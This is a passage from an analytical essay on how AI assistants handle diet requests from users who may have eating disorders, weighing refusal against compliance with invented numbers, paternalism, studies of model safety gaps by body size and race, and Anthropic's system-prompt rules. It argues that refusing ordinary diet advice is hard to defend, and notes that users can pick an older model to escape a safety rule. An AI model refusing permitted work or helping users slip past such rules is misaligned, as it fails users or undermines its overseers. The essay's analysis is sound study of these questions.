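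H is also an average across at-risk users, most of whom might ignore a plan while a few relapse and one dies. The formula lets enough small conveniences outweigh a death, and many people would reject that trade regardless of the totals.

Refusing to provide a diet plan also affects the user's wellbeing. A refusal can humiliate a healthy user or send an ill one to a pro-ana forum, but it can also prompt someone to reconsider. The plan's effect is the difference between what happens after the user receives it and what would have happened without it.

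The biggest omission is the range of answers between complying and refusing. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes a medical model from 1980 with two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor does nothing below the lower threshold, treats the patient above the upper one, and orders a test in between. An assistant can test by asking what the plan is for or whether a doctor is involved, though the answers are less reliable than a blood test because users can lie.

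The assistant can also give less than the full plan. Suppose it explains why very-low-calorie diets need supervision and offers a more adequate meal plan instead, and that, again with invented numbers, this gives other users 0.6 units of benefit and does at-risk users 1 unit of harm. With B = 1 and H = 10 for the full plan, this answer is better than the full plan when p is above about 4%, and better than declining when p is below about 38%. A company that made its assistant choose between complying and refusing would rule out the best answer across most of the range where the risk is uncertain.

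### The charge of paternalism

Many people will object that an adult's diet is none of the assistant's business. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* proposes that one person treats another paternalistically by interfering with their liberty or autonomy, without their consent, only because it will do them good. Failing to act can count as interference, but it is unclear exactly what counts. The entry gives the example of a father who leaves one child's share of his money to a sibling to manage because he doubts the child's sense with money. The child had no right to the money, so it is hard to say what liberty the father has taken away.

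Declining to write a diet plan is much less clearly paternalistic than lying to the user or hiding information she has a right to, because she remains free to write the plan herself. So an assistant that cares about her wellbeing should admit that it is choosing not to write the plan, instead of pretending that it is unable to calculate the calories.

Even if declining is paternalistic, some kinds of paternalism are easier to defend than others. Weak paternalists interfere only when people choose means that will defeat their own ends, as when someone who wants to be safe doesn't wear a seatbelt. Strong paternalists also interfere with ends they consider mistaken. Weak paternalism is enough to justify declining when a woman who wants to recover asks for an 800-kilocalorie plan. If she is at peace with starving, declining requires strong paternalism, and anyone who argues that assistants should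 aim at the user's wellbeing has to admit that.

Refusing every diet request is what philosophers call impure paternalism, because it restricts more people than it protects. Most of the people refused would have no eating disorder and would go without help for somebody else's benefit. That can be fair when the refusal harms them very little, as with an 800-kilocalorie plan that few people should follow alone, but refusing advice on losing a few pounds is much harder to defend.

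Anderson and colleagues answer the paternalism objection by asking for the user's consent. Users would choose between a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them and a coach that challenges them. The assistant would briefly explain any disagreement, and the user could overrule it. Anderson and colleagues admit that defaults and labels would still steer people. This is a good answer for most life advice but a poor one for anorexia, because a woman who wants to starve will choose the concierge or immediately overrule the coach. The assistant would then be following her stated preferences again.

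Another reply is that she may come to agree. *Perspectives on Involuntary Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa* cites a study of patients who had denied needing admission to hospital. After two weeks of inpatient treatment, 41% of them accepted that they needed treatment. That is a large share in so short a time, but the other 59% hadn't changed their minds, and some of the 41% may just have stopped arguing. Yan and colleagues reviewed 40 papers on coercive treatment, and only three reported empirical research.

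The same review links patients' sense of coercion to feeling that the treatment team isn't listening, and recommends offering choices wherever possible. An assistant can easily do that by letting the user decide whether to talk about food, their evening or something else.

*Positive Alignment* (2026) asks whether individuals, communities, AI companies, democratic institutions or some combination should decide what is good for people. At present, the companies make most of these decisions. This is a serious worry on contested matters such as religion or how hard to work, but a much smaller one on whether starvation is bad for people.

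### Larger users and supervised patients

Larger people, who already get many unwanted comments about their weight, may resent an assistant that treats their request for a diet as a possible symptom of an eating disorder.

Tests of current models suggest that the opposite failure is also common. *Safer for Whom?* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) used Winecoff and Klyman's categories to grade three models' answers to 97 questions from an online eating-disorder community. The researchers repeated each question with short descriptions of the user that differed in details such as body mass index, a measure of weight relative to height. When the description gave a high index instead of a low one, safety scores were about 15 points lower out of 100 for two of the models and 25 points lower for the third.

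Some of this gap may be justified, because someone who is already very thin and wants to lose more weight is in more immediate physical danger. But the questions came from a community where eating disorders are common, so a high body mass index was little reason to be less cautious. Larger people can also have severe restrictive disorders. Maxwell told Winecoff and Klyman that she went undiagnosed for 19 years because of the kind of advice that assumes they can't, and that she almost died.

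The best reply to both complaints is to base caution on the request instead of the user's size. If an 800-kilocalorie diet needs supervision, it needs it for everyone, and an assistant that tells every user so isn't singling out larger people. This doesn't settle whether larger people would benefit from ordinary weight-loss advice, on which experts disagree.

A refusal could leave patients on supervised diets without help on a treatment their doctor chose, though they lose less if their clinic supplies the plan. They may still want to ask at nine in the evening why they feel dizzy, or whether a change to their medication matters, and an assistant that refused to discuss the diet at all would let them down. An assistant can answer such questions, and tell them when to ring the clinic, without designing a diet for them.

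### Worse sources and missing clinicians

If the assistant declines, the user may turn to a more harmful source. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) warns that overly restrictive answers lead people to disengage or find ways around them, while uncritical compliance abandons a duty of care. Winecoff and Klyman write that when Instagram restricted searches for certain pro-eating-disorder hashtags, users invented new spellings, and those who adopted them participated more and endorsed the harmful content more.

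This finding is weaker evidence against moderation than it seems, because the people who learned the new spellings were probably the most committed to begin with. It doesn't show how many others gave up looking. Moderation has done clearer harm when platforms removed posts about recovery along with pro-ana ones, which left some users feeling erased. An assistant would make the equivalent mistake if it ended the conversation whenever someone mentioned an eating disorder. If it refuses to write an extreme diet plan but still has a useful conversation with the user, they have less reason to go to a forum.

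Some clinicians doubt that chatbots should try to look after these users at all. *Chatbots Are Dangerous for Eating Disorders* (Psychiatric Times, 2025), by the psychiatrist Allen Frances and a co-author, argues that users give chatbots an authority they don't deserve, and advises patients to avoid AI therapists until safe, specialised ones exist. A general assistant usually has only the user's messages to go on, whereas a clinician can weigh a patient, order a blood test, notice that she has gone quiet and see her again next week. Clinicians also have a professional duty to their patients and can lose their licences for neglecting it.

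This is a good reason for an assistant not to diagnose anyone or run their treatment, and an equally good reason not to write them a restrictive diet, which also requires knowing about their health. Someone doesn't need a clinician's duties to decline to help with something dangerous, and a friend with no medical training wouldn't write the plan either. Several of Winecoff and Klyman's experts also thought chatbots might help people recognise early symptoms, or think about getting help before they felt ready to tell anyone, which matters when there are too few specialists.

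### What the four users would get

If a user asks for an 800-kilocalorie diet plan and gives no context, the assistant would decline to write it, explain that such diets need medical supervision and ask what the user hopes to achieve. It would help with a more moderate plan if nothing suggested an eating disorder. An assistant following stated preferences would write the restrictive plan for a user who preferred not to explain himself, but one aiming at his wellbeing would probably still decline, because the plan is unlikely to do him much good.

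After the disclosure, p is close to 1 and the answer is clearly no. Unlike an assistant following her stated preferences, one aiming at her wellbeing would give the same answer if she said only "I have anorexia", or said a week later that she no longer wanted to recover. Because of the disclosure, the assistant might also leave the calorie count out of her lentil soup recipe, and it wouldn't congratulate her on losing weight. A refusal alone would do little for her, so the assistant would also offer to help with her next meal or with a message to her treatment team. Wang and colleagues found that explicit signs of an eating disorder raised the models' safety scores by 10 to 14 points, so current models already act on disclosures to some extent.

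Any risk is enough reason to refuse the purging request, because secret purging benefits nobody. But the user may be in physical danger and may have told no one else, so a bare refusal would miss a chance to help. The assistant would tell them that purging can disturb the heartbeat even at a normal weight, that fainting or an irregular heartbeat needs urgent care, and that it is willing to talk about what happened today.

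An assistant that cared only about the user's feelings tonight might write the messages in the pro-ana request, since they would bring pride and a sense of company. Over any longer period the messages would do harm, even though they contain no dieting methods. An assistant aiming at the user's wellbeing would decline to cheer them on and talk with them about being hungry and wanting to hold out. It also shouldn't try to become their only company. Anderson and colleagues note that AI companies earn more when people keep chatting, even when chatting less would be better for those people, and this user might gain more from ringing a friend than from another hour with the assistant.

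## Judging who is at risk from what they write

An assistant that aims at the user's wellbeing needs to estimate how likely the user is to have an eating disorder or be close to one. This takes little guesswork for three of the four test requests. In one, the user discloses an eating disorder, and in the other two, the user asks for help with purging in secret or continuing to starve, which is strong evidence of one. The bare diet request is harder to judge because the assistant has only one sentence and whatever else the user has mentioned.

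### Clues in a conversation

A user may say explicitly that she has anorexia or is relapsing. In other cases the assistant has to infer the risk from her vocabulary, her goals or her feelings about food, though both kinds of evidence can mislead.

| Evidence | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | "I was in treatment for anorexia last year" | Rarely false, but many ill people never make one |
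| Community jargon | "UGW", short for ultimate goal weight | Parents, researchers and former members know the slang too |
| Weights and goals | A thin user wants to lose more | People mix up units or leave out their height |
| Guilt or fear about food | "I had toast and I feel disgusting" | Plenty of ordinary dieters talk like this |
| Age | A mention of homework | Teachers and parents mention homework |
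| Earlier messages | A question about skipping family dinners, an hour before the diet request | The first question may have been about someone else |
| Saved memory | A note from the spring that the user was in recovery | Notes go out of date, and families share accounts |

Implicit clues matter a great deal because anorexia can feel like a goal to the person who has it. Wang and colleagues point out that people may not see their behaviour as disordered, or may not want to tell a chatbot about a diagnosis. An assistant that waited for a disclosure would not recognise that these people are at risk.

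Signs of risk also build up over time. A question about the calories in an apple suggests little by itself, but more if the same user wrote twenty minutes earlier that she couldn't face eating in front of her family. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes one attempt to connect such messages, in which a separate model writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, about earlier conversations that raised a serious concern. ChatGPT keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to such a concern.

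In OpenAI's tests, safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 50% when the warning signs came earlier in a long conversation, and by 39% when they came from other conversations. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so it is hard to tell how many cases the system still gets wrong.

The work covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but OpenAI doesn't mention eating disorders. They would not fit the design well, because safety summaries are for rare, acute danger, while someone can live with a restrictive eating disorder for years and ask hundreds of ordinary-looking questions about food.

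### How much one clue should change the answer

Suppose that 5% of the people who send a certain diet request are at risk. Suppose also that a particular clue, such as guilt after eating, appears in the messages of 60% of them and 10% of everyone else. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Out of 1,000 people:

| | Clue present | Clue absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
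| At risk | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Not at risk | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Chance of being at risk | 24% | 2% | 5% |

The 24% is 30 out of 125. Bayes' theorem gives the same result directly:

(0.60 × 0.05) / (0.60 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.24.

In the earlier example, where a plan did 1 unit of good for each healthy user and 10 units of harm to each at-risk user, the assistant should decline if the chance that the user is at risk is above 9%. So it should decline when this clue is present and write the plan when it is absent.

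Three out of four people the assistant turns away are well, but it still does much better than an assistant that ignores the clue. It loses 1 unit of good for each of the 95 well people it turns away. The 20 at-risk people who don't show the clue get the plan, which does 200 units of harm. Overall the assistant does 855 − 200 = 655 units of good, compared with 450 if it writes the plan for everyone and zero if it declines everyone.

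For some requests, the clue doesn't change what the assistant should do. The threshold for declining the 800-kilocalorie plan could be as low as 1%, so the assistant should decline with or without the clue. For an ordinary plan for gradual weight loss, the illustrative threshold was 25%. A user who shows the clue is just below that, so the assistant should help either way.

The chance that someone is at risk also depends on the setting. If only 1% of the people asking are at risk, a person who shows the clue has a just under 6% chance of being at risk. On an eating-disorder charity's website where half the visitors are ill, a visitor who doesn't show the clue still has a 31% chance.

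A second clue of the same strength would raise the 24% to 65% if the two were independent, but they seldom are. Someone who knows the slang of pro-ana forums will often have a goal weight as well, so the second clue would raise the figure to less than 65%.

### More caution or better judgement

Telling an assistant to be more careful may help less than a company worried about misses might hope. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same requests under different system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. Some prompts stressed answering, while others stressed refusing or asking for clarification. Gupta and Tanwisuth then used signal detection theory to measure separately how well each model told safe requests from unsafe ones and how readily it refused. The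 system prompts affected how readily the models refused more than how well they told the requests apart.

Let H be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and FA the share of safe ones. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(FA) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)].

A higher d′ means better discrimination, while a lower c means only that the model refuses more readily. The system prompts mainly changed c, which averaged 0.30 under prompts that stressed refusal and 0.55 under prompts that stressed answering. All 13 models had a lower c under the refusal prompts. Discrimination depended mostly on the model.

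The clue in the example has a d′ of about 1.5. Suppose a stricter instruction makes the assistant catch 80% of at-risk users instead of 60%, with the same d′. It will then also turn away 24% of healthy users instead of 10%. Out of 1,000 people, it protects 10 more who are at risk, which is worth 100 units, but 137 more healthy people lose their plan, so it does slightly worse overall. If the assistant had instead caught 80% through better judgement, and still turned away only 10% of healthy users, it would have done 100 units more good than the original.

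Gupta and Tanwisuth didn't study diet requests, and many of the unsafe requests in their benchmarks would be unsafe whoever sent them. Diet requests are probably harder to sort because the danger depends so much on the person asking. The three commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, also answered only 28 to 30 requests each.

### Ninety-seven questions from a forum

Wang and colleagues tested more directly whether models notice signs of an eating disorder, using 97 questions from an online forum. In one paraphrased example, somebody close to their "UGW" (ultimate goal weight) asks how to lose a lot more weight within a month. They sometimes call the forum pro-anorexia, but it presents itself as a source of support for people with eating disorders and body dysmorphia. The label affects how to read the results, because a support forum also attracts people who are trying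 to recover.

The researchers sent each question alone and then with 16 different user profiles. A language model had written the basic profiles in the casual style of eating-disorder accounts on X, with details such as a pet or a favourite band. A script added two of three facts:

- race (White, Black or Asian)
- gender (female or male)
- body mass index (low or high)

This gives six combinations of race and gender, six of race and body mass index, and four of gender and body mass index. About 70% of the profiles also mentioned an eating disorder outright. Three open-weight models, Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.6-27B and the much larger GLM-5.2, each answered all 1,649 versions.

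Anthropic's Claude graded every answer on the seven categories of harm that Winecoff and Klyman drew up with experts. An answer earned 2 points in a category for low risk, 1 for medium and 0 for high, so with s₁ to s₇ as the seven grades,

safety score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₇) / 14.

An answer with five low grades, one medium and one high gets 11 of 14 points, or 79%. The researchers left flat refusals out of the score, but the models refused only 0.04% of the time.

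The formula gives all seven categories the same weight, which is hard to defend. An answer that included a purging method but was otherwise faultless would lose 2 points and still score 86%.

To check Claude's grading, a clinician graded answers to 30 of the questions, giving 628 grades in all. Agreement was good, with a weighted kappa of 0.77, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Claude and the clinician gave the same grade 74% of the time. Claude was more lenient in 18% of cases and stricter in 7%, so the published scores probably make the models look somewhat safer than they are. However, some of the disagreement may be because the clinician, unlike Claude, could not see the original questions.

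The models gave high-risk answers about twice as often when they received only the question as when they also received a profile. Adding a profile raised the average score by six to eight percentage points, to 83% for GLM, 80% for Gemma and 68% for Qwen. GLM scored only three percentage points higher than Gemma, though it is about 25 times larger. Explicit signs of an eating disorder raised the score by 10 to 14 percentage points, which is roughly one and a half to two of the formula's 14 points.

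The bare questions often contained the forum's slang and other signs of illness, and the models frequently missed these signs or failed to act on them. The models did worst on general diet advice and on avoiding encouragement of disordered behaviour, and best on not helping users conceal their symptoms. But Claude's grades for concealment were also the most often more lenient than the clinician's, in 25% of cases.

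In one category, answers got worse after an explicit sign of illness. The models became more careful about food but often failed to correct misconceptions in the question, such as narrow ideas about who counts as really ill. A user who doubts that she is thin enough to deserve treatment needs that misconception corrected, and a cautious answer about calories doesn't do that.

### Who gets the safer answers

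The safety of answers varied most with the user's body size. Low-weight profiles got safer answers than high-weight ones, by about 15 points for Gemma and GLM and 25 for Qwen. Women got safer answers than men, and White users got safer answers than Black or Asian users, but these gaps were mostly under five points. Answers to Black and Asian users didn't differ significantly in safety.

The body-size gap is hard to interpret because the low-weight profiles described a symptom of anorexia, while the high-weight profiles described a common medical goal. Each profile that mentioned weight gave a current body mass index and a lower one as the goal. In the low-weight profiles, the current figure was between 14 and 17.5, which is already underweight, so the wish to lose more was itself a sign of anorexia. In the high-weight profiles, it was between 30 and 40, and the goal never fell below 20, which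 is in the normal range. A fairer test would give the larger user an equally worrying goal, such as losing the weight dangerously fast.

That explains some of the gap, but probably not all of it, since most of the profiles also mentioned an eating disorder. It can't explain the gaps by race and gender, because the researchers compared profiles that were otherwise identical.

Women are more likely than men to have an eating disorder, but that doesn't necessarily justify the gender gap. Suppose that the 5% in the example were 8% for women and 2% for men. With the clue, the chance of risk would be 34% for a woman and 11% for a man, both above the 9% threshold. Without it, the chances would be about 4% and 1%, both below. In either case, the assistant should give women and men the same answer. Known rates also partly reflect whom doctors have diagnosed, so an assistant that relied on them would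 repeat the doctors' oversights.

### Recognising an illness on paper

Models do far better when someone describes a case and asks what is wrong. *Benchmarking Generative Artificial Intelligence Against Human Judgment in Eating Disorder Case Recognition* (Linardon and Messer, 2026) gave ChatGPT-5.4 descriptions of a person with a restrictive eating disorder, varying the person's weight, and compared its answers with published answers from clinicians.

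| Weight in the description | ChatGPT identified a possible eating disorder | Clinicians did |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 100% | 47% |
| Average | 100% | 21% |
| Higher | 90% | 16% |

ChatGPT recommended specialist treatment every time, whatever the patient's weight, while 17% to 35% of the clinicians did. Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5 gave similar results. In a smaller comparison in *Artificial Intelligence in Anorexia Nervosa Care*, Witkowska and Bzikowska-Jura (2026) gave ChatGPT and Gemini the case of one patient with anorexia, and both recognised the disorder.

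These results are hard to reconcile with a 25-point gap by body size. Differences between the models may partly explain this, but the task was different too. With a case description, the model is given the symptoms and asked for a diagnosis, whereas when a forum user asks for help losing weight, it has to recognise the illness unprompted and change its reply accordingly. An assistant that can identify anorexia can still help someone who has it to lose weight. Linardon (2026), in *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care*, also cautions that nobody knows how well these skills carry over to real patients, whose symptoms are rarely as clear.

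Less clear cases also reveal bias. In *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,152 cases, keeping the clinical text constant while changing the patient's gender, race, age, income, English or place of residence in a short introduction. They asked ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, for a single diagnosis. The models named anorexia almost every time when the symptoms were clear, but the patient's race changed the diagnosis when they were ambiguous.

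| Patient in the ambiguous cases | Diagnosed with anorexia | Diagnosed with major depression |
|---|---|---|
| White | 25% | 25% |
| Black | 16% | 62% |
| Latine | 7% | 71% |
| Asian | 46% | about 15% |

McCalla and colleagues describe Black patients as over six times more likely than White patients to get a depression diagnosis, but that figure is an odds ratio. The percentage of Black patients who got the diagnosis was about two and a half times the percentage of White patients, which is still a serious disparity.

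In one of the ambiguous cases, the patient denies being preoccupied with food or weight, and a careful clinician might well think of depression first. But the models shouldn't diagnose depression much more often when a patient with the same symptoms is Black. They also diagnosed anorexia less often in poorer patients (20%) than in richer ones (27%), in line with the old idea that it is an illness of the well-off.

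The models diagnosed anorexia more often in men than in women (30% against 18%), the opposite of the stereotype. They never diagnosed depression in 720 answers about White women, though the figures imply that they did so for about half of the White men. Only the introduction changed, so a gap this large is odd, and somebody should repeat the experiment before anyone draws conclusions about gender from it.

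An earlier study, *Exploring Biases of Large Language Models in the Field of Mental Health*, found a much smaller effect. Schnepper, Roemmel and colleagues (2025) wrote four versions of each of 30 published cases of anorexia and bulimia, in which the patient was a man or a woman with a male or female partner. They then had ChatGPT-4 fill in standard questionnaires for the resulting 120 cases. It scored eating-disorder symptoms almost identically for men and women (5.65 and 5.61) but rated men's mental quality of life somewhat lower (12.8 against 15.1).

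### Asking before guessing

When the evidence is thin, an assistant can ask for more. Suppose it asks the 125 people who showed the clue whether they have ever had an eating disorder, and half of the 30 at-risk users say yes. It can then help those 15 properly. But the other 15 are among the 110 people who say no, so about 14% of that group is at risk, which is still above the threshold. A "no" is a poor reason to provide the full plan, though it may justify a more moderate one. Asking everyone else would mean questioning 875 more people to find about 10 more who are at risk.

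How an assistant asks about risk probably matters. "Do you have an eating disorder?" can offend a healthy user and makes it easy for an ill one to deny it. "What are you hoping will change?" is a normal question to ask anyone who wants a diet. One user might answer that they need to lose weight before a knee operation, and another that they want to disappear.

Developers may be discouraging clarifying questions by accident. Gupta and Tanwisuth note that standard safety tests often score such a question as a refusal. A company that trains its models to refuse less on those tests may also be training them to ask fewer of these questions.

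Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, tested how much it helps when users explain their circumstances. They collected advice on health and money from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had another model grade its safety. When the grader knew nothing about the user, it gave the advice 5 out of 7 (safe). When it knew that the user was highly vulnerable, it gave the same advice 3 (somewhat unsafe). The researchers then included as many as five facts about the user in each question. The new advice scored nearly 4, so the extra context helped vulnerable users, but the score was still below 5. No human expert checked the grades, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size.

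The people surveyed also seemed to know what to mention. On health questions, the five facts they were most likely to volunteer included, on average, 4.5 of the five that professionals most wanted to know. This is encouraging for most kinds of advice, but users with anorexia may be least willing to mention the most important fact.

Users can also give false context, such as a claim of professional authority, so a model has to weigh what they say. A claim is evidence that a user is well only if people who are well make it more often than people at risk do. If both groups make it equally often, the chance that the user is at risk stays at 24%.

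Disclosures deserve more trust than reassurances because hardly anyone would lie to get a more cautious answer, whereas a false reassurance may get the user a restrictive diet plan. The assistant can consider what would happen if a claim were untrue without accusing anyone of lying. If a self-described nurse asks why very-low-calorie diets need supervision, the assistant can simply answer, because the information does no harm even if she isn't a nurse. If she asks for a complete restrictive plan, a false claim could do a lot of harm, and a real nurse can get the plan from her clinic.

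### The privacy cost of inferring an illness

An assistant that reads its users more closely also infers things about their health that they chose not to tell it. If it saved the note "may have an eating disorder" for every user who showed the clue in the example, 95 of the 125 notes would be wrong. A wrong guess does little damage if it affects only one reply, but a saved one can make the assistant overly cautious about recipes for months, or come up when the user is showing her husband something else. Notes based on what people wrote can also be wrong. The safety summaries that OpenAI tested averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy.

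Telling a user that they seem to be at risk can also do harm, even when the assistant is right. Linardon writes that privacy is one of the main worries patients and clinicians have about these tools, and that general chatbots fall outside the oversight that usually applies to dedicated mental health tools. Many people confide in a chatbot because nobody they know is watching. If they start to suspect that it is assessing them, they may say less, leaving the assistant with fewer clues.

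The same methods work on whole communities. Linardon describes a study that used 2.6 million tweets to train models to write like different online groups, then gave each model a screening questionnaire. The model that imitated a pro-eating-disorder community scored much higher than the others. *Detecting Eating Disorders From Social Media Content* (2026) presents detection from people's posts as a way to offer support to millions, given ethical safeguards. It also criticises platforms' current systems for lacking transparency. A company could also use such a system to find customers for slimming products. Wang and colleagues warn against using their results to profile users or infer diagnoses from demographic characteristics.

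An assistant can give much of the help a user needs without diagnosing her. If she writes that she feels disgusting after eating toast, it can respond to that feeling, leave calorie counts out of its reply and save nothing to memory. Saving a note is most justified when she has disclosed an illness herself, and the assistant can then ask whether she wants it to remember.

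## Following written principles and rules

An assistant with a principle-based target follows values or rules written before the conversation. If a rule forbids diet plans for people with anorexia, the assistant declines to write one even for a woman who no longer wants to recover. It doesn't have to work out what she would want on reflection or choose between theories of wellbeing. When a company publishes its rules, outsiders can read them and object.

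However, an assistant's answers can't be better than the rules it follows. The people who created anorexia coaches on Character.AI also decided in advance how their characters should behave.

### From a document to an answer

Training a model on a principle is the slowest way to get it into an assistant. In constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic published in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a written principle and rewrites it. Developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principles better, and developers train the assistant further to give the kind of answer it picks. These comparisons replace some of the user ratings that developers would otherwise rely on. For example, a woman who is starving herself might give a thumbs up to an answer that praises her discipline, but a model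 comparing answers against a principle about her health should pick a different one.

OpenAI has used a related method called deliberative alignment. Its researchers show a model a request with the relevant policy and collect answers in which the model reasons about that policy. They then remove the policy from the prompts and train the model on the answers, so that it learns to recall the policy without seeing it.

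After this training, the principle remains only as a tendency in the model, and changing it takes more training. A company can much more quickly change a system prompt, which the model reads along with the user's message. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude gets one at the start of every conversation on the company's website and in its mobile apps. Updates to this prompt don't apply to the API, which other companies use to build products on Claude, so the maker of a calorie-counting app would have to write its own rules or rely on Claude's training.

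Anthropic sometimes uses the prompt to patch faults in a new model. In testing Fable 5, released in June 2026, it found that some answers about suicide and self-harm had got worse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that prompt updates largely dealt with this while the company worked on a fix in training.

A company can also run classifiers, separate models that score messages or replies for particular dangers. When the score is high, the company can block the reply, show the user a helpline or pass the request to another model. Anthropic redirects some requests from its Fable models to Opus 5, mainly to prevent misuse in areas such as cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) says this happens in under 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic may also attach a reminder to a user's message when a classifier fires. Its published list includes reminders about images,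 cybersecurity and ethics, but none specifically about eating disorders.

A classifier could probably catch a request for help with secret purging. It would do much worse on a diet request that gives no context, because a man preparing for an operation and a woman with anorexia can type the same words.

### Judgement or rules

A council can ask motorists to drive carefully past a school, or it can set a limit of 20 miles an hour. The limit is easier to check and harder to dispute, but it also applies to ambulances unless the council writes an exception.

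Anthropic mostly asks Claude to act with care rather than follow fixed rules. Its constitution, published in January 2026, describes the values it wants Claude to have and explains the reasons for them. The document contains only a few absolute prohibitions, such as helping to make weapons that could kill large numbers of people. Anthropic argues that rules fail in cases their writers didn't foresee, and that training on a narrow rule can teach a model something broader and worse. For example, training a model always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't serve the person, might teach it that it is the kind of entity that puts protecting itself before looking after people.

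Anthropic also accepts that rules are more predictable and harder to manipulate, and that they suit cases where mistakes would do serious harm or judgement is unreliable. Both conditions apply to diet requests from people with eating disorders, who may also be very persistent.

Suppose that a model judges every message afresh and wrongly provides a restrictive plan one time in ten. If a user rewords the request ten times, and the attempts are independent, the chance that she gets a plan is

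1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65.

If a fixed rule cuts the error rate to one in a hundred, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds falls to about 10%. These rates are invented, and real attempts aren't independent, since a user learns which wordings work. That learning makes persistence a bigger problem for case-by-case judgement, because the user needs only one success.

### What the constitution asks of Claude

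Anthropic's constitution for Claude has no rule for eating disorders, so Claude has to apply the document's general principles. Anthropic asks Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as to what they want now. Claude shouldn't flatter people or encourage them to depend on it in ways they wouldn't endorse on reflection. Asking what a user would endorse works well for most people, but a woman who wants to starve herself might sincerely endorse relying on a chatbot that helps her do it.

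Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. If someone wants help with something legal that is dangerous only to themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally lean towards autonomy. Anthropic also considers paternalism and moralising disrespectful. An 800-kilocalorie diet is legal and mainly endangers the dieter, so if Claude followed only these principles, it might well write a plan for an adult who gave no other details.

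In the constitution, Anthropic also asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would be best across the whole group. Claude talks to so many people that each answer works more like a policy than a single decision. A dangerous enough request may deserve a refusal even if only one sender in a million would use the answer to hurt others, but Claude can help with a harmless request even if most senders have bad intentions.

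This is similar to the earlier calculation with p, B and H, but without the numbers. For the bare diet request, Claude would picture the man with a surgery date, many people who want to be thinner by summer, and some people with anorexia. It might then decide that the full plan would do too little good to justify the harm. Picturing this range of people can also improve the wording of a refusal, because Claude can decline without implying that the user is ill.

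Anthropic's most extreme examples concern people who would harm others, whereas a person with anorexia would be harming herself. The constitution gives no formula for weighing one person's autonomy against another's relapse, so two careful readers could imagine the same thousand people sending a request and reach different answers.

A draft that users extracted from Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 dealt with diets more directly. It listed dietary advice beyond the usual safety thresholds as an example of something an operator could switch on, for instance when a service had confirmed medical supervision. Under such a provision, a hospital could set up Claude to discuss very-low-calorie diets with its patients.

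### A ban on numbers

Anthropic has put a much more specific rule in its system prompts. Once a user shows signs of disordered eating, Claude should give no precise guidance on nutrition, diet or exercise for the rest of the conversation, which means "no specific numbers, targets, or step-by-step plans". Anthropic's stated reason is that such details could trigger or encourage disordered eating, even when Claude means them to support healthier goals or to warn of the dangers.

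The ban on figures and plans first appeared on 16 April 2026 in the prompt for Opus 4.7, which is in Anthropic's *System Prompts*. The February prompts for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 don't contain it, but they already told Claude not to encourage or facilitate "disordered or unhealthy approaches to eating". The programmer Willison (2026), who compared the two Opus versions in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, therefore isn't quite right to describe disordered eating as something that Anthropic hadn't previously mentioned by name.

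| Model | Date of prompt | Ban on numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | No |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 17 February 2026 | No |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | Yes |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | Yes |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 November 2026 | Yes |
| Opus 5 | 9 November 2026 | Yes |
| Opus 4.6 | 9 November 2026 | No |

The last row is odd because Anthropic updated the Opus 4.6 prompt on the same day as the other two but left the rule out (*Claude Opus 4.6 system prompts*, 2026). Users can still select Opus 4.6 from a menu, which lets them avoid the rule. The prompts for Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, very likely include the rule, since those of their immediate predecessors do.

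Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) adds a second rule, that Claude shouldn't invent psychological explanations for why someone restricts, binges or purges. If a user says only that she has been making herself sick, Claude shouldn't tell her that she is trying to regain control after a painful childhood. It can ask her what connections she sees. This seems wise, because a chatbot's confident explanation could easily be wrong, and she might believe it.

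The same prompt tells Claude not to name a diagnosis that the user hasn't disclosed, so Claude must notice signs of disordered eating and adjust its answers without telling the user that she may have an eating disorder. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8 system prompts* (2026) also tells Claude not to cite its system prompt as the reason for what it does, because users can't see it and an appeal to hidden rules would replace the real reasoning.

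If a user asks why she can't have a calorie target, Claude should answer honestly. It can say that numbers sometimes make eating harder for people who feel guilty about food, so it would rather not give any. This explains the rule without diagnosing her.

### Objections to the ban

**Numbers can help people recover.** Therapists often ask patients with bulimia to eat three planned meals and two or three snacks a day, because long gaps between meals lead to binges. Taken literally, the rule forbids Claude to repeat this advice, because it contains numbers and is a kind of plan. A woman following a dietitian's meal plan might ask whether she can substitute a larger yoghurt for one the shop didn't have. The most worrying case is someone with an eating disorder who also has type 1 diabetes and needs carbohydrate figures to work out her insulin doses.

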